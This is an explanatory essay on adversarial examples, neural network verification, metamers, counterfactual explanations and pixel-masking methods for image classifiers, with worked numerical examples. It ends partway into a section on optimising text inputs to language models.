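In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that faint patterns in photographs help to predict the label, so a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them.

Their definitions cover two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* from images to numbers, scaled to average 0 with variance 1. It is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above 0, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above 0 even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an adversary can push the average below 0, so that the feature tends to indicate the wrong label.

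They analyse a case with two bell-shaped clusters of data, and a small version shows why training favours such features. Suppose dogs average +1 on a first measurement and cats average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. On a second measurement the averages are +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time. But the average dog, at (1, 0.1), scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering both measurements by about 0.12 brings that score to 0, the decision boundary. If the classifier used only the first measurement, the change would have to be 1. Adding the second measurement therefore makes the classifier both more accurate and easier to fool.

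To test whether real networks rely on features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose another class, such as "cat", and searched for a small change that made an ordinary classifier assign the photograph to that class. The changed photograph still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat" and added it to the training set. After repeating this for the whole collection, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

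They chose the new class in two ways. In one version they picked it at random, so an image's label had almost no connection with what people see in it. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, for example labelling all dogs as cats. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

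| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with a fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the network in the last row reached 43.7%. If it had learned only what people see in its training images, it would have called every test dog a "cat" and got almost everything wrong. It must therefore have learned a good deal from changes that are nearly invisible, and these must resemble something in real photographs of the labelled class.

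Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on the images with fixed new labels. The better a design learned from those images, the more often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. One would expect this if the networks learn similar non-robust features.

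They also tried to remove such features from the data. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same response as the photograph in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network given only ordinary training on the adjusted images was accurate and fairly robust. When they instead matched the responses of an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

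### Objections to the claim

Ilyas and colleagues discuss several objections in the paper, including one from Gabriel Goh. He examined whether the search adds a little of what people would recognise as a cat when it pushes a dog towards "cat". If so, a network trained on the random labels could owe some of its accuracy to visible features. Goh found that these features could account for only a small part of it. The version with fixed labels is less affected because the visible dog in each image is much stronger than any trace of a cat and would lead the network to the wrong answer.

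Goh also noticed that adding a useless fine pattern to a useful robust feature can produce a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but reply that it can't explain their results. If the altered images had contained only useless patterns, networks trained on them would have failed on ordinary photographs.

Preetum Nakkiran's objection is harder to answer. He constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and can't teach a new network to classify ordinary photographs, so they don't exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues respond that they never ruled out other causes, and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features. They also say the result supports their account, since examples that don't exploit shared features shouldn't fool other networks. *Adversarial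 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) sides with Nakkiran and calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

The experiments are strong evidence that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data, but the title of the 2019 paper overstates this, because some adversarial examples are bugs. The difference matters for debugging. Retraining the same design on the same data will probably produce the same non-robust features, so the remedy has to change the data or the training objective. Retraining may remove a blind spot in one set of weights, although the new weights are likely to have blind spots of their own.

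The argument also affects how to interpret images from activation maximisation. If a network relies on faint patterns, a prior that removes them from the image also removes part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network depends on such features. For an ordinary classifier, the noisy image from an unconstrained search may therefore show what the network uses more accurately than a clear one, though it is of little use to a reader.

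### From a failed search to a proof

When projected gradient descent finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss. Exact verification can settle this by checking whether any input in a specified region makes the network violate a specified property, such as keeping the correct label. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

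Most verifiers exploit the simplicity of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Each ReLU has two cases, and the network is linear once the verifier has fixed the case for every one of them. As an example, take an input *x* between −1 and 1 and the score

1.2 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose a positive score means "yes", and the task is to prove that the answer is always "yes". A quick bound treats the two ReLUs separately. Each can be as high as 1, so the score is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the claim. It is too low because the two ReLUs can't both be 1 for the same *x*. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If *x* is 0 or more, the second ReLU is 0 and the score is at least 0.2. If *x* is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the score is again at least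 0.2. The two cases cover every possible input, so the verifier has completed the proof without running the network on any input.

This strategy of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with each ReLU that needs a split, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion cases. In a small region, many ReLUs stay in one case throughout and need no split, so the size of the region is often as important as the size of the network.

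The annual competition for verifiers shows what is feasible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results for seven tools, most of them obtained under time limits of a few minutes or less per question. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on six of the 25 benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
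| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

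The vision transformers are the clearest case in which a search found no adversarial example and a verifier then proved that none existed. Each colour value could change by up to 1/255. The benchmark's designers ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, then dropped the images for which it found an adversarial example and those that a simple method could verify. α,β-CROWN proved that 125 of the remaining 200 images had no adversarial example within the allowed changes. But these transformers have only two or three layers, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%, far below the 95.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for an ordinary network.

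α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 colour values, so the perfect score doesn't mean that verifiers can handle every region around a full-size photograph. No network in the competition was close to the size of a current language model.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. One benchmark consists of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, which must be wrong. Rounding is another problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Their suggested longer-term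 goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### Recovering an image from its internal response

Neither attacks nor verifiers reveal which large changes leave a network's response the same. Inversion is one way to find out. Mahendran and Vedaldi record a layer's response Φ(*x*₀) to a photograph *x*₀ and look for an image *x* that

minimises ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*₀)‖² / ‖Φ(*x*₀)‖² + λ*R*(*x*)

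The first term measures the mismatch between the two responses, and *R* is a prior that favours smooth, natural images. If the reconstruction shows a dog's face in the wrong place, the layer may not have kept the face's position. If the fur has the right texture, either the layer kept that texture or the prior filled it in.

A layer with fewer numbers than the image can't preserve all the information in the image. CaffeNet, for instance, takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 colour values, and has a layer of 4,096 numbers. Keeping all 4,096 fixed puts that many conditions on the image, which typically leaves at least 150,491 independent directions in which a very small change to the image has no effect on the layer.

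A classifier has to discard some information, because it should give the same answer when a dog moves to the left or the light changes. This becomes a fault when the classifier also discards information that people need to recognise the dog. A prior can hide this fault by making the optimised image readable.

### Metamers

A metamer is an input that produces the same internal response as another input, though the two may look different. The term comes from research on human perception, where two physically different colours can look identical because they excite the eye in the same way. In the two-feature network, (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) are metamers for the output, since both score 5.

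Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to compare networks with people, following a 2019 study led by Feather. To make a metamer, they recorded a network's response to a photograph at one stage, then used gradient descent to adjust white noise until the response at that stage matched. The objective is the mismatch term from inversion, without the prior. In a network that passes information only forwards, a match at one stage also produces a match at every later stage, including the decision, but earlier stages can still respond differently.

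A found image had to pass two checks. The match had to be far better, by three separate measures, than the match between random pairs of natural images. The network also had to put the found image in the same class as the photograph. These checks make it unlikely that a strange-looking metamer is the result of a poor search.

People then sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. The experiments covered ten image classifiers, five of them trained on unusually large datasets. People recognised the objects in metamers from early stages, because these images still looked much like the photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones. Many of those metamers looked like noise to people, but the network classified them as reliably as the photographs.

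The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken words. Listeners chose from 793 words, and metamers from late stages sounded like noise to them. Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained without class labels, and networks trained on images in altered artistic styles, which reduces reliance on texture. Metamers from the late stages of these networks were mostly unrecognisable too.

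Adversarial training made image classifiers' metamers easier to recognise in every case, but training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. A smoothness prior in the search also made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, though by less than adversarial training did. None of these measures made late-stage metamers as recognisable as photographs.

### Two separate limitations

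A network can have one of these limitations without the other, and a repair for one may not fix the other, as Feather and colleagues explain. One set of images contains everything that people would put in the same class as a certain photograph of a dog, and another contains everything that the network would put in that class. Adversarial examples are images in the people's set that are missing from the network's set. Training can extend the network's set to include more of the people's set without removing the unrecognisable metamers, which are noise images that only the network puts in the class.

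The measurements agree with this. Across 26 image classifiers, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But most of that correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers far more often from the version that smooths its signals before reducing their resolution. The benefit appeared mainly at intermediate layers and was small at the last ones, so how a network is judged depends on which layer the researcher matches.

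Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50, and the metamers that people recognised tended to be the ones that other networks recognised. This suggests that many of the changes a network is insensitive to are specific to that network and not required by its task. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often transfer between networks.

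People might have similar peculiarities that go undetected because researchers can't run gradient descent through a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since changes to training and design made the networks' peculiarities much weaker. *MAME* studies human perception more directly, using feedback from human observers to search for metamers.

Each search returns only one image from the enormous set with a given response, and that image may not be representative. The set also includes the original photograph and possibly many other recognisable images. The experiments show that even a near-perfect match in a late layer doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the object, but they don't show that most images with a given response look like noise. Passing the test would also prove little, because a network that copied its input would pass.

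### All the inputs that share an activation

A single unit leaves even more freedom than a layer, since it puts only one condition on the image. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, define the inverse set of a neuron as all valid inputs whose activation lies between two chosen values:

*z*₁ ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *z*₂, with *x* a natural-looking image

For the two-feature network, the inputs that score between 4 and 6 form a diagonal strip that covers one sixth of the allowed square. Activation maximisation would return only the corner (3, 3), which is outside the strip.

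A neuron's inverse set contains the images that give it an activation within a given range. Nobody can list this set for a neuron in a deep network, so Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán draw a varied sample from it. They maximise the distances between the sampled images while keeping every activation within the range, and use a generator to keep the images realistic. To save time, they optimise ten images together until all ten are in the range, then take further steps inside it and keep the images from those steps. This usually gave them 500 images per neuron.

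Images that gave CaffeNet's "volcano" neuron an activation between 50 and 60 included erupting volcanoes, clouds of ash, and lava flowing through water with no volcano visible. Images with lower activations still showed volcanoes, but with less lava and smoke. The neuron's activation thus seems to depend heavily on lava and smoke, a dependence that a single image of an erupting volcano would not reveal.

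Activation maximisation can give a misleading picture of what a neuron detects. Other researchers had identified one hidden neuron as a face detector. Images with activations between 170 and 200 showed mostly human faces, while those between 260 and 300 showed the furry faces of dogs. Someone who looked only at the strongest response might call the neuron a dog-face detector and miss its response to people. Natural images rarely produce the highest activations, so the middle of the range may be a better guide to how the neuron behaves in ordinary use.

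The method can also require two neurons to be active at once. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán combined the face neuron with the neuron for "toilet seat", and the search returned images with a face in the middle that activated both neurons. A researcher could use this kind of search to look for a plausible input that would make the network confuse two classes.

These samples look nothing like the noise that Feather and colleagues obtained, mainly because of the generator. The inverse set is defined to contain only natural-looking images, which excludes noise with the same activation. The distance measure also matters. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compare images by the responses of an early part of CaffeNet. When they instead measured distance between the numbers that control the generator, the images had large white patches and barely looked real.

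## Explaining one decision by what would change it or suffice for it

A counterfactual explanation reverses a decision through a change that people can understand. An adversarial example also reverses a decision, but people can't see the change, so it tells them little about the reasons for the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of an applicant who doesn't get a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got one with £45,000. The explanation gives the current values of certain variables and the values that would have led to another result, with everything else unchanged. The applicant can use it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

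### Distance against a different decision

To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues search for the input *x*′ that

minimises λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*′) is the network's output, *y*′ is the output that the person wants, and *d* is a measure of distance. The first term pulls *x*′ towards the wanted output, and the second holds it near *x*. They solve the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

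In the two-feature network, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, the case (2, 1) scores 5. Let *y*′ be 0 and *d* the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 0.04, the best input is (1.7, 0.6), which scores 2.5. With λ = 1, it is about (1.42, 0.23), which scores 0.19. As λ grows further, the best input approaches (1.4, 0.2), the boundary point that DeepFool's formula gives.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance, which divides the change to each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data, and adds up the results. Minimising this sum tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easier to explain. Dividing by the deviation also makes the answer depend on the data as well as the network. If *a* and *b* vary equally, the smallest change that takes (2, 1) to the boundary lowers *b* to 0 and *a* to about 1.67.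 If *b* varies only a quarter as much as *a*, each unit of change to *b* counts four times as much, and the smallest change leaves *b* alone and lowers *a* to 1/3.

Their test on data about law students shows that a poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic inputs. A small network predicts a student's first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3, they used the plain squared distance to search for an input with an average prediction. The search raised the grade average to 3.5 and moved race from 1 to −0.3, although 1 stands for black, 0 stands for white and −0.3 has no meaning. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even a very large change in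 them adds little to the plain distance.

Apart from the distance used, searching for a counterfactual is the same as searching for an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest change that DeepFool looks for as "a counterfactual by a different name". But an adversarial example leaves the correct label unchanged, so the new decision is a mistake, whereas a counterfactual has to describe a situation that could really occur, and the new decision may well be right. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider it at least as important that the new input comes from a possible world as that it is close to the original.

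### An unnoticeable change to a loan application

A plausible change can also be too small for anyone to notice. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*, found such a change for a network that predicts whether a mortgage applicant will default. Lowering one rejected applicant's loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the home) by 0.0076 was enough to change the network's decision. On a home worth $300,000, that is $2,280. The ratio could range from 0 to 2, so the change is 0.38% of the range, almost exactly the 1/255 by which an attack on an image may alter each colour value.

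The size of a change therefore can't distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial example. A tiny change that flips the decision also doesn't prove that the network made a mistake, since any rule with a cut-off treats some nearly identical applicants differently. For example, a bank that refuses every loan above 80% of a home's value will reject an application at 80.1%, even if it would accept the same application at 80%.

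Looking beyond the boundary is more informative. If larger changes in the same direction also lead to approval, the applicant has learned something general about the decision, but if approval occurs only in a small pocket surrounded by rejections, the search has probably found a quirk. Zhang and colleagues report that reductions greater than 0.0076 also lead to approval if the applicant keeps to a single-family home, with similar results for a condominium. The direction also makes sense, because smaller loans in the training data are less likely to end in default. Nobody would notice a change this small, but that alone does not make it adversarial.

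Even a stable change can be bad advice. Another small, stable correction for the same applicant changed the debt-to-income ratio and the interest rate, but it tended towards a higher interest rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reflects the crisis of 2007–2009, when many loans with very low rates went into default. The correction describes the network accurately, but paying a higher rate is unlikely to make the applicant a safer borrower. This correction may be the more useful of the two for debugging, because it points to a possible spurious feature.

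Zhang and colleagues also propose a simpler safeguard, where the user sets a minimum size for corrections and the search excludes smaller ones as adversarial. This could exclude the meaningful change of 0.0076 while accepting a larger one that makes no sense.

### From one correction to a region of corrections

The three properties in the title of the paper have exact meanings. A correction is minimal if it is as close as possible to the original input. It is stable if every input within a set radius of the corrected one also gets approval. It is symbolic if it describes a whole region of inputs by a formula. The mortgage network has 21 features and 1,000 ReLUs, but the search may change only five of the features, two at a time. For each of the ten pairs, it works as follows:

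1. A gradient search finds one small correction, changing a single feature at each step.
2. The program fixes the pattern of active ReLUs at the corrected input, as a verifier does, so that a set of linear inequalities describes all the approved inputs with that pattern.
3. The program switches one ReLU to reach a neighbouring region, provided that a solver finds approved inputs on the shared border. It repeats this until no neighbours remain or it has collected 100 regions.
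4. It grows a triangle inside the combined regions to give the applicant a simple rule.

The program then discards unstable corrections and returns the closest of the rest. For the applicant above, the required radius for the loan-to-value ratio is 0.025. A correction at the centre of a stable region must therefore reduce the ratio by at least 0.0076 + 0.025 = 0.0326, or $9,780 on a $300,000 home. Unlike the smallest change, this reduction gives the applicant a margin for error.

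Every input in the final region leads to approval, which testing scattered points could not prove. But the method can miss smaller corrections. It found stable corrections for 85 of 100 rejected applications and took about 20 minutes for each. The average distance was equal to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by 19.5 percentage points. The applicant furthest from approval would have needed a credit score 100 points higher for most types of property.

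A faithful explanation does not justify the decision. This network caught 90% of the applicants who went on to default, but its precision was only 6%. About 94 of every 100 applicants it flagged would have repaid, and a better network would have helped them more than a correction.

### Steering an image generator

An image has no short list of features that a person could sensibly change. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) keep the changes plausible by searching through the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns random noise and a text description into a picture over many steps. Their sampling method always produces the same picture from the same noise and text, so the optimiser can follow the classifier's gradient back through the generator, as in activation maximisation, and adjust the noise and the numbers that represent the text.

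Suppose the task is to turn a photograph of a dog into one that the classifier labels "cat". A captioning model first describes the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach", and a search finds settings with which the generator reproduces it. The method then replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and reuses the generator's record of which words affected which parts of the picture, so that the layout stays similar. Starting from this edited picture, the optimiser looks for the *x*′ that

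maximises log *p*(cat | *x*′) − *d*(*x*′, *x*)

where *p* is the classifier's probability. The distance *d* counts only changes outside the object, since a cat must differ from a dog but the beach can stay as it is.

In a user study, participants rated 76.0% of these counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method. They preferred the new images in 59.5% of cases and the earlier method's in 18.1%. These figures measure how realistic the images are but don't measure their faithfulness.

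### Differences between classifiers, and units that respond to background

With a different objective, the same search can compare two classifiers. Augustin and colleagues maximise the difference between the probabilities that classifiers *f* and *g* give to a class:

*p*ᶠ(*y* | *x*) − *p*ᵍ(*y* | *x*)

When *f* was an adversarially trained vision transformer and *g* an ordinary one, the objects kept their shapes but gained smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The ordinary network's confidence fell to zero while the adversarially trained one's rose. This supports earlier findings that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape.

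A comparison between CLIP and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet found more surprising errors. Given the class names as text, CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then looked up similar photographs in LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also mislabelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's test photographs as steel arch bridges. Counterfactuals for these photographs mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP uses shape to separate the two classes.

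To study units, they searched for changes to the background while holding the object nearly fixed. In a ResNet50, raising the activation of one unit that contributes to the class "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. A unit for "prairie chicken" responded to dry grass in the same way. The classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly with the unit's activation, although the animal hardly changed.

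They also examined a direction that combines several units and contributes to "great white shark". When they maximised it in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, the surface of the water changed and the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark", though no shark appeared. This is better evidence of a spurious feature than an image of water alone would be, because the fireboat and the alligator were still visible.

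### Whether the generator supplied the change

As in activation maximisation, the generator may produce details that the classifier ignores. This objection partly applies to DiG-IN, because the generator has already turned the dog into a cat before the classifier is used. Augustin and colleagues note that these initial edits often get low confidence from the classifier and change more than necessary. The optimisation therefore does make a difference, but the final image doesn't show how much.

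This objection applies less to the comparison between classifiers, since both receive the same picture and the objective rewards only the difference between them. The check on LAION photographs is stronger still, because Stable Diffusion did not make them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that counterfactuals from pretrained image decoders can drift from the original picture, and discusses the view that faithfulness should come before plausibility.

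A good generator doesn't rule out adversarial examples either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier can behave erratically even among realistic images. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated changes may change the decision, but a clear change to the mouth would be a better explanation. Their method trains a copy of the classifier that responds more smoothly, follows the copy's gradient, and stops once the original classifier's decision has changed. However, smoothing may steer the search away from the kind of irregularity that someone debugging the network hopes to find.

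The usual scores don't reliably distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an ordinary adversarial example. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports how often the decision changes, how similar the original and altered images look and how realistic the results are, along with ratings by vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. An adversarial example could do well on the first three measures, because it reverses the decision and leaves a real photograph almost unchanged.

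Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, add a check on what caused the reversal. Their method moves an image's internal representation along one direction at a time, such as an SAE latent, and a generator draws the result. They count an edit only if it changes the real classifier's decision and can be shown to move the intended feature. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, they found that rail tracks were one shortcut, with 40 such reversals along that direction, and graffiti was another. Looking only at the latent that dominates the dataset would have turned up "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier separates two kinds of railway car.

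The image pairs also corrected misleading latent names. The latent called "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture. The method needs no gradient search for each image and is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods, but it can only find shortcuts that have a direction in its dictionary.

Researchers have also begun to use such edits to test models' explanations of their own answers. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. An image editor then alters the evidence that the explanation cites. For instance, if the model answers that it is raining and gives people's umbrellas as the reason, researchers could remove the umbrellas and ask again. An unchanged answer casts doubt on the explanation, but only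 once someone has checked that the editor removed the umbrellas and changed nothing else, including any wet pavement.

### Many counterfactuals for one decision

A decision usually has many counterfactuals. In the two-feature network, the decision for (2, 1) could change at any allowed point on the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 5. A loan applicant might succeed with a higher income, a smaller loan or a different home, and an explanation that mentions only one of these can leave out the one the applicant could manage. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points.

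Searches from different random starts may reach much the same answer, so Bender and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, force the searches to differ. If the first counterfactual for a picture removes a bow tie, the next search is not allowed to alter the bow tie and must change something else, perhaps a hat. In their 2026 paper, they acknowledge that this works only for features in separate places. It can't separate the colour of fur from its texture, because both cover the same part of the picture.

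A prediction can have many counterfactuals, so one that leaves a feature unchanged does not prove that the prediction is independent of that feature. In the law-school example, the search changed a black student's race, which showed that the prediction depended on race for that student. Had it changed only the exam score, race might still have mattered. Wachter and colleagues found such a case in the same network, where some counterfactuals changed the race of black students but none changed the race of white students.

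### The part of an image that suffices

The reverse question is which part of the input is enough for the decision when the rest is missing. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, answer it by optimising a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are, and those with a value of 0 give way to a blur, a constant colour or noise. If *f*(*m*) is the class's probability for the masked image, the search for a sufficient part

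minimises λ × (amount kept) − *f*(*m*)

The related search for the smallest part whose removal destroys the decision

minimises λ × (amount deleted) + *f*(*m*)

The part of an input that suffices for a decision can differ from the part that must be removed to change it. If a photograph shows two dogs, either one may be enough for the model to predict "dog", but a mask has to cover both to change that prediction.

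The deletion mask can expose a spurious feature. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. They looked at some of the class's training photographs, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. A mask is easy to test this way because it specifies an edit that anyone can make.

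Fong's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), presents this method and a later one, extremal perturbations, as ways to describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, and treats the study of internal representations separately. A mask over the spoon shows that the spoon matters, but not how the network detects it.

### Five per cent of the pixels

The sufficient part of an image can be meaningless to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels *S* for which

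*f*(*x*ₛ) ≥ τ

where *x*ₛ is the image with all other pixels replaced by an average value, *f* is the probability of the predicted class and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find one, their procedure masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least, then repeats this with the remaining pixels. The last survivors provide the subset. Trying every remaining pixel at every step takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a 32 by 32 pixel image and more than a billion for one of 224 by 224. For large images, they therefore rank the pixels by the gradient and mask many at once.

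On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough, on average, for a classifier to reach 99% confidence. Four people shown images with 5% of the pixels left classified only 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown whole images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where people see nothing relevant. They also found overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network.

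On ImageNet, the Inception v3 classifier needed on average only about 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the border. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. On CIFAR-10, the subsets were smaller for images that the network misclassified, even though it was less confident about those images. Its errors therefore seem to rest on less evidence than its correct predictions.

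### Masked images are unnatural too

Photographs don't look like a few scattered pixels on a uniform background, so a network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. The replacement value can even determine which features count as sufficient. In the two-feature network, suppose masking sets a feature to 0. Keeping only *a* from the case (2, 1) gives a score of 1, so *a* suffices for "yes", while keeping only *b* gives −1. If masking instead sets a feature to 1.5, the middle of its range, the score is 5.5 with both features masked. Nothing from the original input is then needed for "yes", so we learn nothing useful by asking which features suffice.

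Fong and Vedaldi saw a related problem in practice. Some of their masks fooled the network without deleting the object, by adding swirls along the rim of a cup or sharp patterns in the sky. To prevent this, they shifted the mask at random, penalised rough edges and optimised the mask at low resolution. They then simplified the masks and tested them on 5,000 images with all three kinds of replacement. The class's probability fell quickly with each kind, so the result did not depend on blur alone.

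Carter and colleagues trained new networks on masked images to test whether the pixel subsets work only because masking confuses the original network. If so, a network trained on masked images should learn little that helps it classify new ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where "selected" pixels are those the procedure kept.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
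| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The new networks did almost as well with 5% of the pixels as the old ones did with whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. Yet when one ResNet18 classified subsets with 94.8% accuracy, another ResNet18 trained on the same whole images classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The data evidently contain many such patterns, and different networks learn different ones.

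The retraining experiment has a weakness because the pixels in every test image were selected partly by the original network, to support its own prediction. If this selection tends to keep pixels on the left for ships and on the right for frogs, the new network could learn to infer the original prediction from the pixels' positions alone. We would then expect the two networks to have closely matching accuracies, as they do. The lower accuracy with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because their positions don't depend on the prediction. A cleaner test would keep the same pixel positions in every image.

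## Searching over text in language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a logit for every token that could come next. Researchers can search for text that most strongly activates one of the model's units, makes the model continue with a chosen word or triggers a hidden behaviour. The objectives are much the same as for images, but an optimiser can't change one word gradually into another the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness.

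### Small steps that lead to no token

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. OpenAI's older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers for each. The gradient shows how to change these numbers to increase a unit's activation, but almost every possible list of numbers corresponds to no token.

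Suppose the two features of the small network, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, are the embedding of a single token. The vocabulary has three tokens, at (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0.9, 2.9), which score 5, 8 and 9.3. A gradient step from (2, 1) leads to (2.3, 1.4), which is not a token, and rounding to the nearest token leads back to (2, 1). If the optimiser continues to the best point, (3, 3), and only then rounds, it ends at (3, 1) and misses the highest-scoring token, at (0.9, 2.9).

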